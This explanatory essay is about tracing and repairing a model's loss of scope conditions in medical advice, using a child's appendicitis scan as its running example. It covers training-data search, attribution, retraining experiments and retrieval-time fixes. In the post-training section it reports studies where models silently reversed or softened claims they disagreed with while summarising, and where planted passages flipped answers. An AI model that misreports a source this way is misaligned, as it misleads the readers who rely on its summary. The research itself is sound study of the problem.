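| Access | Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only | Ask for the exception, supply the source, vary the prompt | Whether the model can recall and use the condition | Whether the training text contained it |
| Checkpoints (saved versions of the model) | Compare answers before and after post-training | When the answer changed | What in that stage changed it |
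| The training text | Search for the claim with and without its condition | Whether the condition was there, and how often | Whether that affected the answer |
| The ability to train models | Remove conditions at random and retrain | The average effect of removal | The cause of one particular failure |

### With only the model

Asking the model for the exception tests whether it can recall the advice, and supplying the source tests whether it can use the advice. Neither test shows whether the advice was in the model's training text. A model that names the exception may have worked it out from general knowledge about children and radiation. If it can't name the exception, it may never have read the advice, or may have read it without learning it.

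The prompt is easier to investigate because the tester can change it without changing anything else. If the model stops recommending ultrasound when the user asks for a one-word answer, the request for brevity is at least part of the cause.

An instruction meant to keep a model's summaries faithful can make them less faithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose claims the models disagreed with. Google's Gemma 3 12B often reported the claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer, and the researchers counted these summaries as faithful. When they told it to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of its own, its share of faithful summaries on one group of sensitive topics fell by 26.3 percentage points.

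Decoding settings need the same one-at-a-time check, since a low temperature has reduced one kind of distortion and increased another.

### Before and after post-training

For some open models, anyone can download checkpoints from several stages of training. A tester can give each checkpoint the same unfinished sentence, such as "In the United States, the usual first scan for a boy of seven with suspected appendicitis is", and compare the probabilities of "ultrasound" and "CT". An unfinished sentence is a fairer test than a question, because a model that has only been pretrained has had little training in answering questions. If ultrasound is more likely before post-training and CT is more likely afterwards, the model had learned the condition and post-training weakened it.

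Zahraei and colleagues compared checkpoints in this way, using 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which the models agreed with in one version and disagreed with in the other. The researchers measured how much less often a model faithfully summarised the version it disagreed with.

For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, this gap was 4.2 percentage points after supervised finetuning, which trains a model on example answers. It rose to 31.2 points after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. On documents about safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The share that only softened it, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims", rose from 2.3% to 4.9%.

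When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they misreported 37–46% of them with a plain prompt, mostly by adding hedges that the posts didn't have. So post-training doesn't simply make models drop qualifications. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise says that post-training reduces some errors that models copy from their data, such as common misconceptions, but may make others worse.

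Comparing checkpoints shows when a change happened, but not whether the data or the training method caused it, because each stage changes both. Zahraei and colleagues therefore also trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data. After DPO, the overall gap was 20.2 points instead of 21.8. The difference was small because faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety-related documents but fell slightly on factual and mathematical ones. In another experiment, they changed the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred one, and repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

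These two experiments are good evidence that preference data can change how a model reports a source. But they concern claims the model treats as false or harmful, and "CT is the usual first scan in adults" is neither.

Hedges may be lost for a different reason. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on reward models, which score answers during post-training. Those models scored plain statements higher than statements expressing certainty, and gave negative scores to statements expressing doubt. Training on such scores could teach a model to drop "I think", but may affect "in adults" differently because it doesn't express doubt.

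The effect of further training on specialist text is less clear. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared scientific models with the general models they came from, using paragraphs on 2,500 concepts. The scientific models sounded slightly more certain (a median of 4.87 against 4.84 on a six-point scale), but they gave their own words lower probabilities. In one model family, the scientific version sounded less certain at both sizes.

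A difference of 0.03 is too small to support much of a conclusion, especially since the team used Pei and Jurgens's scorer, which can miss increases in certainty when a text already scores high. The scientific models also differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

### Searching the training text

An investigator with the corpus can check directly whether the advice about children was there. A public tool already searches all the training text of several open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which takes a model's answer and finds phrases in it that appear word for word in the training data. For the largest model, that data comes to 4.6 trillion tokens. The developers sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program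 can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

The tool traces what the model wrote, so it is poorly suited to finding what the model left out. For the answer "CT is the usual first scan", it can find pages with those words, but it doesn't search for advice about children. It retrieves at most ten documents for each phrase, so its results don't show how common the unqualified claim is. It first displays only 80 tokens around the match, which may leave out a heading such as "Adults" further up the page. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer.

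Exact matching also misses a claim when it is reworded, a limitation that *TRACEALIGN* (2025) acknowledges in a similar index. For example, "Children should have an ultrasound first" and "sonography is the initial study in paediatric patients" share almost no words. A better search would start with every passage that mentions appendicitis and a scan, including synonyms for either term. People or an LLM judge could then sort the passages by whether they recommend CT for adults, recommend CT without naming a group, or recommend something else for children.

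Suppose the search finds 80 passages that recommend CT for adults, 900 that recommend it without naming a group, and 20 that recommend ultrasound for children. The corpus contains the advice about children, but the model may have learned the more common pattern instead, as Zhang and colleagues' models did. If the search finds nothing about children, it may have missed relevant passages. To test this, the investigator should add passages that word the advice about children in different ways to a copy of the corpus, then check how many of them the search finds.

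### Why a correlation isn't enough

A model's wording can resemble its training text without that text being the cause. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in several collections of text and in answers from six commercial models. The frequency rankings matched moderately, with Kendall's tau ranging from 0.33 to 0.53, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

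The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had trained on those collections. Even if the models had, ordinary English usage would explain some of the match. "May" is more common than "presumably" in most kinds of writing, so a person who had never read these texts would probably produce a similar ranking.

The cause is also hard to identify when a model leaves out a scope condition such as "in adults". If the model leaves it out mainly on topics where its training text also lacks it, the text may be the cause. But writers may leave it out because they assume the patient is an adult, and the people who rate answers in post-training may assume the same. The correlation between the text and the model's answers would then appear even if the model had learned the omission from the raters.

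### What developers disclose

Abu Ahmad and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' training data included the concepts in their test, but many of the developers don't fully disclose what the data contains.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is meant to be broad rather than technically detailed. An investigator could learn from a list of sources that the developer had crawled a hospital's website, but not that a filter had dropped its page on children or that a rewriter had cut "in adults" from another page.

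FinePhrase's rewriting prompts and the resulting dataset are public, which makes it much easier to find the step that removed a condition. For most commercial models, only the developer can find that step.

### Tracing an answer to particular documents

*Data attribution* tries to estimate which training documents affected an answer. The ideal test would leave out one document, retrain the model and see what changed, but nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. An *influence function* estimates the result from the finished model. In its basic form, the influence of a document *z* on a question and answer *q* is

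I(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Here ∇L(*z*) and ∇L(*q*) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the answer. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss as the parameters change. Roughly, a document scores high if training on it would make the answer more likely. H is too large to calculate for a language model, so every practical method uses an approximation.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on facts that a model had learned only when the relevant sentences were in its training text. In one corpus, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. Many of the others mentioned only one half. Some of those may still have helped, since the model learned many facts even after the obvious sentences were deleted.

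In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to scope conditions. They taught a model invented rules that sent an object, such as a vehicle, to one of two queues depending on a single property, such as whether it had stalled. None of the standard gradient-based methods found more than 32% of the documents that taught a rule. A keyword search did well, but only because each rule had its own distinctive words, whereas a qualification such as "in adults" appears in millions of unrelated documents.

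The team found that the useful evidence sits in a few tokens, while the standard methods average over the whole document. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, then

∇(−log *p*) = (1 − *p*) ∇(−log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]).

When *p* is 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* is 0.01, so a token the model has learned very well contributes almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues used the loss on the right-hand side, without the factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens. This raised the share of relevant documents found by 35–72 percentage points across several methods. The change looks promising for scope conditions, which also span only a few words, but these gains came from artificial documents.

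A single influence score can also mislead. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which traced a model's values to edited Wikipedia text, warns that one method's scores depend on the order of the training documents and can be noisy if they come from a single run. Some tools look for similar text instead of measuring influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this approach a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

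Even a perfect attribution method can't identify a document that is missing from the training data. If a filter removed every page about children, attribution would return pages about adults, and the investigator might blame those pages for an error that began with the filter.

### Removing evidence and retraining

Retraining a model without particular text can test whether that text matters. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), researchers looked for text that might indirectly teach 15 grammatical patterns, removed it and trained new models. For every pattern, accuracy fell further than when they removed a matched random set. They also found that text with similar wording isn't necessarily important to what a model learns.

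*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) used controlled removal to study how a learner avoids extending a pattern too far. English speakers say "Dad boiled the water" but not "Mom laughed the baby", although adults rarely correct children who make this mistake. One theory is that children keep hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" when "Mom laughed the baby" would have been shorter, and infer that the shorter form is probably wrong. A rival theory is that every use of "laugh" helps children learn this, including "the baby laughed".

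To separate the theories, the researchers trained small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They made two versions of the text for each of six verbs. They removed every sentence of the "made the baby laugh" type from one version, and an equal number of other sentences with the same verb from the other. For "laugh", they removed 99 of 1,781 uses from each version, so the verb was equally common in both. They trained five models on each version, with different random starting points and data orders, and measured the probability the models assigned to 100 wrong sentences per verb.

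If the first theory were right, removing "made the baby laugh" should have made "laughed the baby" more likely. For most of the verbs, it became less likely. The expected effect appeared only when the researchers removed this type of sentence for all verbs at once (7,452 uses), and it was generally weak.

They suggest that verbs such as "boil", which allow both "boiled the water" and "made the water boil", teach the model that the two patterns go together, so that each example like "made the baby laugh" also makes "laughed the baby" more likely. In support of this, when the models were trained on a sentence with "made", the probabilities of the two patterns tended to move in the same direction.

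A person searching the corpus would have counted "made the baby laugh" as evidence against the error, and only retraining revealed that it made the error more likely. Similarly, the sentence "CT is the usual first scan in adults" could make a model more likely to answer "CT" for everyone, including children.

But grammar is only an analogy. A scope condition states its limit explicitly, while no sentence in the conversations stated that "laugh" can't take an object. Thousands of sentences with many different verbs also support a grammatical pattern, while only a few pages may support a medical rule. And the researchers measured sentence probabilities, not answers to questions.

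In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied controlled removal to 500 facts. They continued training a model trained on English on different versions of a Persian corpus, then tested it in Persian on questions with five possible answers.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
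| Without sentences that name both halves of a fact | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the fact's subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences, but with the facts intact | 7.79% | 47.2% |

The random removal did no harm, so the lower scores came from losing the facts, not from having less text. Deleting only the sentences that named both halves of a fact caused less than half the full drop. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences. If a researcher deleted "in adults" from one sentence, a model might likewise recover it from the heading, the next paragraph or another page.

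### A controlled test of 300 conditions

None of these experiments removed scope conditions from training text and then measured the effect on a deployed model's answers. A developer could do this with 300 claims, each with a condition that changes the right answer.

The developer splits the conditions at random into two sets of 150, then deletes one set from model A's training text and the other from model B's. For "CT is the usual first scan in adults", the developer deletes "in adults" and any heading or other passage that supplies the same limit, including separate advice for children, but keeps the claim about CT. For each condition that stays in a model's training text, the developer deletes a similar amount of unrelated text, so that the two sets differ only in what they lost. Both models then go through the same post-training and answer the same matched pairs.

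Random selection matters because the conditions a real filter removes may be rarer or harder to learn than those it keeps. Swapping the halves makes each condition present for one model and absent for the other. If model B happens to be better overall, the scores for kept and removed conditions rise about equally, so the difference between them changes little.

Across the two models, there are 300 results with the condition kept and 300 with it removed. Suppose 210 of the first group (70%) and 156 of the second (52%) are correct. The effect of removal is 18 percentage points, and if the results are independent, the 95% margin of error is

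1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 300 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 300) ≈ 0.077,

or about 8 points either way. Conditions from the same guideline aren't independent, so the developer should assign each guideline's conditions as a group and expect a wider margin. Training further pairs of models with different random seeds would show how much the effect varies from run to run.

In this example, the models get 48% of the answers wrong when the condition is missing from the text and 30% wrong when it is present. Restoring the missing text would therefore remove 18 of those 48 points, or three-eighths of the errors. The rest have other causes, so repairing the corpus alone would not fix them.

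The developer should count default answers separately from correct ones. Removing the advice about children could reduce the number of "ultrasound" answers without increasing the number of "CT" answers, for example if the model began to answer "MRI" instead. Wang and colleagues scored the wrong sentences separately for a similar reason, since removing "made the baby laugh" also makes that correct sentence less familiar.

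Also testing both models before post-training would help separate two of the causes. If the score for kept conditions fell from 82% to 70% during post-training, the models had learned some conditions they later stopped applying. If the score was 70% at both stages, post-training had no overall effect, though it may have helped with some conditions and harmed others.

Training two large models from scratch takes a lot of compute. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less, which is to start from a saved checkpoint and repeat only part of pretraining with altered documents. But the model may have learned the condition before that checkpoint, which would make removing it from the later documents look less harmful than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented conditions or ones from guidelines newer than the checkpoint. *Rewriting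 History* also found that current ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model has learned, so some copies of a real condition would probably survive the deletion.

The 18 points are an average, so they can't show whether a deletion caused the wrong answer about the seven-year-old boy. To find out, the developer would have to train several models with the advice about children with appendicitis and several without it, on otherwise identical data. If nine of ten models trained with the advice recommended ultrasound and only two of ten trained without it did, the missing text would be a convincing explanation for this error.

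## Restoring conditions when the model is used

A hospital that runs a chatbot on another company's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can control the text the model receives before answering and check the answer before a parent sees it. These repairs don't change the model's default answer, so they have to work again for every question.

### Finding, keeping and using the right passage

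The most familiar repair is retrieval. For the seven-year-old with suspected appendicitis, it works only if the search finds the advice on children, the retrieved passage makes clear that it is about children, and the model applies that advice.

The search can fail because many systems turn each passage into a single embedding. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that when a passage covers several themes, the main ones dilute the details. A long guideline with two sentences about children may therefore rank below a short page that recommends CT. Dividing the guideline into smaller chunks makes those sentences easier to find, and adding "child" to the search terms should also help.

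But small chunks lose conditions more easily. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes chunks that cut a definition off from the text it supports, and suggests overlapping the chunks slightly or splitting documents at paragraphs and headings. An overlap of two sentences won't help if the heading "Children" is ten sentences above the advice. Copying the headings into every chunk is safer, so that the passage begins "Suspected appendicitis, children, first scan". In a table like Gargano and Nelson's, each cell needs its row and column headings.

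A model may stick to its usual answer even with the right passage in the prompt. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model could answer correctly on its own and added a passage edited to support a wrong answer. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer about 20% of the time when told to put the documents first even if they seemed mistaken, and 8% of the time when allowed to rely on its own knowledge.

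So even a strict instruction often fails to make a strong model follow a passage that conflicts with what it has learned. The model should be more likely to follow a true passage about children, because the passage adds an exception without contradicting the advice for adults. The strict instruction also makes a model more likely to follow an outdated guideline. In a separate test of two small models, it increased the rate of harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, but did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers the models corrected when given a correct passage.

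The position of the sentence also matters. On average across the fifteen systems, the edited answer had the most influence at the end of the passage and the least in the middle. On the trivia questions with the strict instruction, the figures were 37.0% at the end and 30.3% in the middle. Individual models differed, so developers should test a position on their own model before relying on it.

### How firmly a model holds what it reads

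In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, when the original Qwen3 8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. The researchers counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. For a hospital, it is an advantage, because a parent who reads "According to the guideline, children have ultrasound first" knows where the advice comes from.

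Push-back is a bigger problem. The researchers had a user ask the model if it was sure, then claim that authoritative sources disagreed. The original model gave up facts from its prompt most readily. A version trained to believe such facts gave them up less readily, and models trained on many documents about the particular fact did so least readily. All the facts were false, so giving them up was often right. But a father who has read that CT is more accurate might object in the same way, and a tester should check whether the model then drops the advice about children.

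### Condition-gated reasoning

Parekh and colleagues' method, *condition-gated reasoning*, removes advice that conflicts with the patient's details before the model answers, so applying the conditions doesn't depend entirely on the answering model. They illustrate it with a 68-year-old who has high blood pressure and narrowed arteries to both kidneys (bilateral renal artery stenosis). Lisinopril is a common first choice for high blood pressure, but doctors avoid it in patients with this narrowing and prefer amlodipine.

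First, a language model extracts relations from the source documents in the form

⟨*u*, *r*, *v*, *C*⟩,

where *u* and *v* are two things, such as a disease and a drug, *r* is the relation between them, and *C* is a list of conditions. A second step compares every condition with the question and marks it true, false or null, which means unknown. For this patient, the three relations in the example come out as follows:

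| Treatment for high blood pressure | Conditions | Comparison with the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril | No narrowing of both arteries, no pregnancy | The first condition is false | Blocked |
| Losartan | No narrowing of both arteries | The condition is false | Blocked |
| Amlodipine | None | Nothing to contradict | Open |

The program then follows a relation *e* only if its gate equals 1:

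G(*e*, *L*) = ∏ 1[*L*(*c*) ≠ false], over all conditions *c* in *C*ₑ.

*L*(*c*) is the mark given to condition *c*. Each bracket is 1 unless its condition is false, so a single false condition makes the product 0. For the seven-year-old, "in adults" is false, which rules out CT, but "in children" is true, so ultrasound remains an option. Finally, the program ranks the remaining chains of relations by similarity to the question's keywords and gives the top three, with their source sentences, to the answering model.

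To measure what the gate adds, the team ran the same system with every relation open. With GPT-5.2 as the answering model, exact-match accuracy on CondMedQA was 57% without the gate and 82% with it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the gate had corrected all 43 wrong answers and spoiled 18 right ones, a split that uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the gate made no real difference.

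The gate also raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.8% on MedHopQA, where most answers don't depend on a patient's condition. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing distracting relations.

Weaker answering models gained less. Qwen2.5 14B scored 55% with the full method and 49% with a step-by-step prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52% and 50%, and its word overlap with the correct answers fell. Differences this small could be due to chance.

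The 82% score doesn't account for search failures, because the team again supplied the correct documents. The team also prompted the model to answer with the shortest standard term, which suits exact-match scoring. This prompt may have helped the method against its competitors, the best of which scored 62%, but it shouldn't affect the comparison of the method with and without the gate.

### Where the gate fails

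The team attributed 11 of the 18 wrong answers to ranking, five to extraction and two to the answering model. One question was about which antibiotic to use for scrub typhus, a bacterial infection, during pregnancy. The system had extracted azithromycin with the right condition, but it ranked relations about doxycycline at the top because they resembled the question more closely, so it answered doxycycline. The team suggests taking matching conditions into account when ranking relations.

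A more basic weakness is that the gate can't block a relation that has lost its condition. If the extractor turns "In adults, CT is the usual first scan" into a relation with an empty condition list, the gate has nothing to compare with a child's age and leaves CT open. The extractor can also separate a warning from the advice it limits. In one of the team's examples, it stores "misoprostol is contraindicated in pregnancy" as a separate relation. If another relation recommends misoprostol for preventing ulcers without mentioning pregnancy, the gate leaves that relation open for a pregnant woman. The answering model then has to detect the conflict, but its prompt includes the rule that warnings about a treatment do not disqualify it. Developers therefore need to measure the retention rate of the extracted relations, as they would for rewritten text.

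Extraction took about 15 seconds per document, so 10,000 documents would take about 42 hours. A hospital can do this in advance, but has to repeat it for each guideline that changes. Every question also needs extra model calls to identify the patient's details and compare the conditions, which delays the answer.

### When the condition is unknown

A null condition doesn't block a relation. If it did, the system could not suggest lisinopril unless the question ruled out pregnancy, and it would withhold much good advice.

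But if a parent leaves out the child's age, "in adults" and "in children" are both null, so CT and ultrasound both remain possible answers. The answering model must choose one answer, and its prompt allows "insufficient evidence" only as a last resort, so it could easily choose CT.

The team also treats false conditions inconsistently. One example, about a boy with no allergies, marks "penicillin allergy" as false but keeps the relations with that condition open, although the formula would block them. Whether a relation should be blocked depends on how the advice uses the condition. "Use this drug unless the patient is allergic to penicillin" applies to the boy, but "use this drug if the patient is allergic to penicillin" doesn't. The system therefore has to store whether each condition is a requirement or an exclusion.

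When a condition is unknown, a better rule would be for the system to work out the answer twice, once with the condition true and once with it false. If both answers are the same, the system can give that answer. If they differ, it should ask the user whether the condition holds or give both answers with their conditions.

In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea. Their program lists the possible answers, finds the missing fact that best separates them, asks for it and passes the completed question to an unchanged model. One test used 487 questions about whether a food was safe for a person whose health condition was left out. The food was unsafe in 186 cases and safe in 301.

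| Model | Unsafe foods missed, direct answer | Unsafe foods missed, after asking | Safe foods rejected, direct answer | Safe foods rejected, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 14 | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 6 | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 26 | 15.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 8 | 23.6% | 18.6% |
| Mistral Large | 9 | 9 | 21.3% | 18.9% |

Asking users for missing information helped Claude most. Gemini rejected fewer safe foods but missed five times as many unsafe ones, which could leave someone with an allergy worse off. Rephrasing the question without getting new information had no consistent benefit. The simulated users answered from a complete record, whereas a real parent knows a child's age but may not know a test result.

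Models can't be relied on to ask clarifying questions unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that ten older models, including GPT-4.1, often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but almost always answered directly when asked to answer it. Adding retrieved passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Retrieval could therefore make a model less likely to ask for the child's age.

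Newer models can be better at asking for missing information when a test gives them an explicit way to do so. In *PSEBench* (2026), which covers reports of patient safety incidents, recent Claude and Gemini models and GPT-5.5 asked about one question per case when a needed fact was missing, but specialised medical models almost never asked. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) still finds that in ordinary conversation, models tend to answer and fill in what the user left out without saying so.

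Asking clarifying questions can also make people check answers less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Some of its answers broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a two-week delivery when the lock had to be installed within one week. People who had first answered clarifying questions spent 55.0 seconds reviewing an answer, compared with 80.7 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

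People who answered the assistant's questions accepted faulty answers more often when the fault was in a part of the decision it had asked about (60% against 43%). The answers they received were also tailored to their preferences, so the questions alone may not explain why this group differed from the other. Still, a parent who has just given a child's age may assume that the system used it correctly. The reply should state the age group, as in "for a child of seven, ultrasound comes first", so that the parent can easily spot a mistake.

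### Showing the source sentence

Quoting the source beside the answer could show a parent that the advice is for adults. The quotation has to include the heading that limits the advice to adults, because quoting only "CT is the usual first scan" makes the unqualified claim look better supported.

Evidence on whether sources help is mixed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people opened at least one source for fewer than half of the answers.

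In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Labels showing confidence or sources had small effects on how people judged the answers, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever label they saw. The experiment measured opinions of the chatbot, so it can't show whether a quoted condition would change what a parent does.

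Citations can also be misleading. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) assessed whether citations suited the user's purpose, came from a suitable source and matched that source. It found that up to 90% of users saw at least one misleading citation. An accurate quotation from a guideline for adults would still be unsuitable for a question about a child.

### Checking the draft

Before the system shows an answer, a second model call can compare the draft with the retrieved passage. It should list the passage's conditions and check whether each one could apply to this patient, whether it would change the recommendation, and whether the draft is consistent with it. If the draft recommends CT for the seven-year-old and the passage limits CT to adults, the system rewrites the answer. No trial seems to have measured how many missing scope conditions this kind of check restores.

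Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft answers lack a needed condition. A checker that finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other drafts would repair 80 answers, leave 20 uncorrected and add needless caveats to 45. If only 10 drafts lacked a needed condition, it would repair eight and add needless caveats to about 50. The check therefore makes most sense for topics where conditions often go missing or where a mistake could cause serious harm. It can't restore a condition that is missing from the retrieved passage.

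### Making a claim less specific

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a method that rewrites a claim until it is vague enough to be reliable. The method samples many answers from the model and groups those with the same meaning. Starting with the most common group, it adds similar groups until they cover a chosen share of the samples, then writes one claim that fits them all. For example, a model asked for the largest city in the United States might answer Los Angeles in some samples and New York in others, and the method would produce "a coastal city".

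The researchers choose the share using questions with known answers, which gives a guarantee of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

If ε is 10% and α is 5%, the method has at least a 95% chance of choosing a setting whose error rate is no more than 10% on similar questions. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model gave fewer false answers than GPT-4o on a difficult question set, but its answers were less specific.

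This method handles uncertainty better than missing scope conditions. If the samples are split between CT and ultrasound, it might return "an imaging scan", which is true but doesn't help the parent. If every sample is CT, the answer stays CT. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a model could meet it while getting every question about a child wrong.

### What readers do with caveats

Adding "this may be inaccurate" to every answer is easy, but there is little evidence that it helps. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. One piece of inaccurate advice was that a headache with visual disturbance was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of participants agreed that it was accurate.

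In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had no consistent relationship with people's willingness to seek a second opinion. They recommend warnings specific to the symptom. Their scenarios didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and no clinician verified the advice, so the survey can't establish what caused the differences it found.

Readers may also stop noticing repeated warnings. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that a disclaimer's placement had no significant effect. Some respondents took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which increased their trust. The sample was small and the survey didn't vary how often people saw a warning, so it is weak evidence that repetition makes readers stop noticing.

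Telling people to be sceptical is no more reliable. *Interacting with fallible AI* tested instructions to distrust and check every piece of AI advice, and found a benefit in only one of four experiments. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

None of these studies tested a condition such as "in adults" inside the recommendation itself, so it is still unknown how often parents notice and act on one.

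### Matching the repair to the failure

A tester can find the faulty step by changing what the model receives. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares the answers a model gives when it receives no evidence, the full context, retrieved passages, or only the supporting passages. If the model correctly recommends ultrasound when given only the supporting passage but recommends CT when given the retrieved ones, the search or chunking probably needs repair.

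*When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a useful way to retest a model on questions that leave out a condition. It removes a decisive detail, such as a dose range, from a question and checks the model's response against a list of what is missing. The tester should also include complete questions, because otherwise a model that always asks for more information would pass.

The repairs below are starting points, and each retest should include new questions as well as the ones that exposed the failure.

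| Test result | Repair to try first | Retest that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The model can name the exception but still recommends CT for the child | Compare the conditions with the patient before answering, using a gate if the extracted relations are reliable | Carry-over falls on matched pairs, while answers for adults and answers with irrelevant details stay correct |
| The model can't name the exception but answers correctly with the exact passage | Add retrieval | Accuracy with the system's own search comes close to accuracy with the exact passage |
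| The search misses the passage about children | Use smaller chunks and add the patient group to the search | The right passage appears in the results for more questions |
| The search finds the passage, but the chunk doesn't mention children | Copy headings and table labels into each chunk | The retention rate of the chunks rises, and so does accuracy on matched pairs |
| The model fails even with the exact passage | Have a person check the passage and answer key, then try a gate or a stronger model | The model answers correctly with the same passage; if not, a person handles these questions |
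| The model recommends CT when the age is missing | Ask for the age, or give both answers with their conditions | The system asks when the age is missing and doesn't ask when the question includes it |
| The model gives up the right answer when a parent objects | Supply the source sentence again with each reply | The model keeps its answer after an unsupported objection and changes it when the parent gives relevant new facts |
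| The answer sounds more certain than its source | Check the draft's hedges against the source | Fewer answers gain certainty, without more answers losing it |
| The answer contains many needless caveats | Keep only conditions that could apply and would change what the user does | Needless caveats fall, while the number of needed conditions stays the same |
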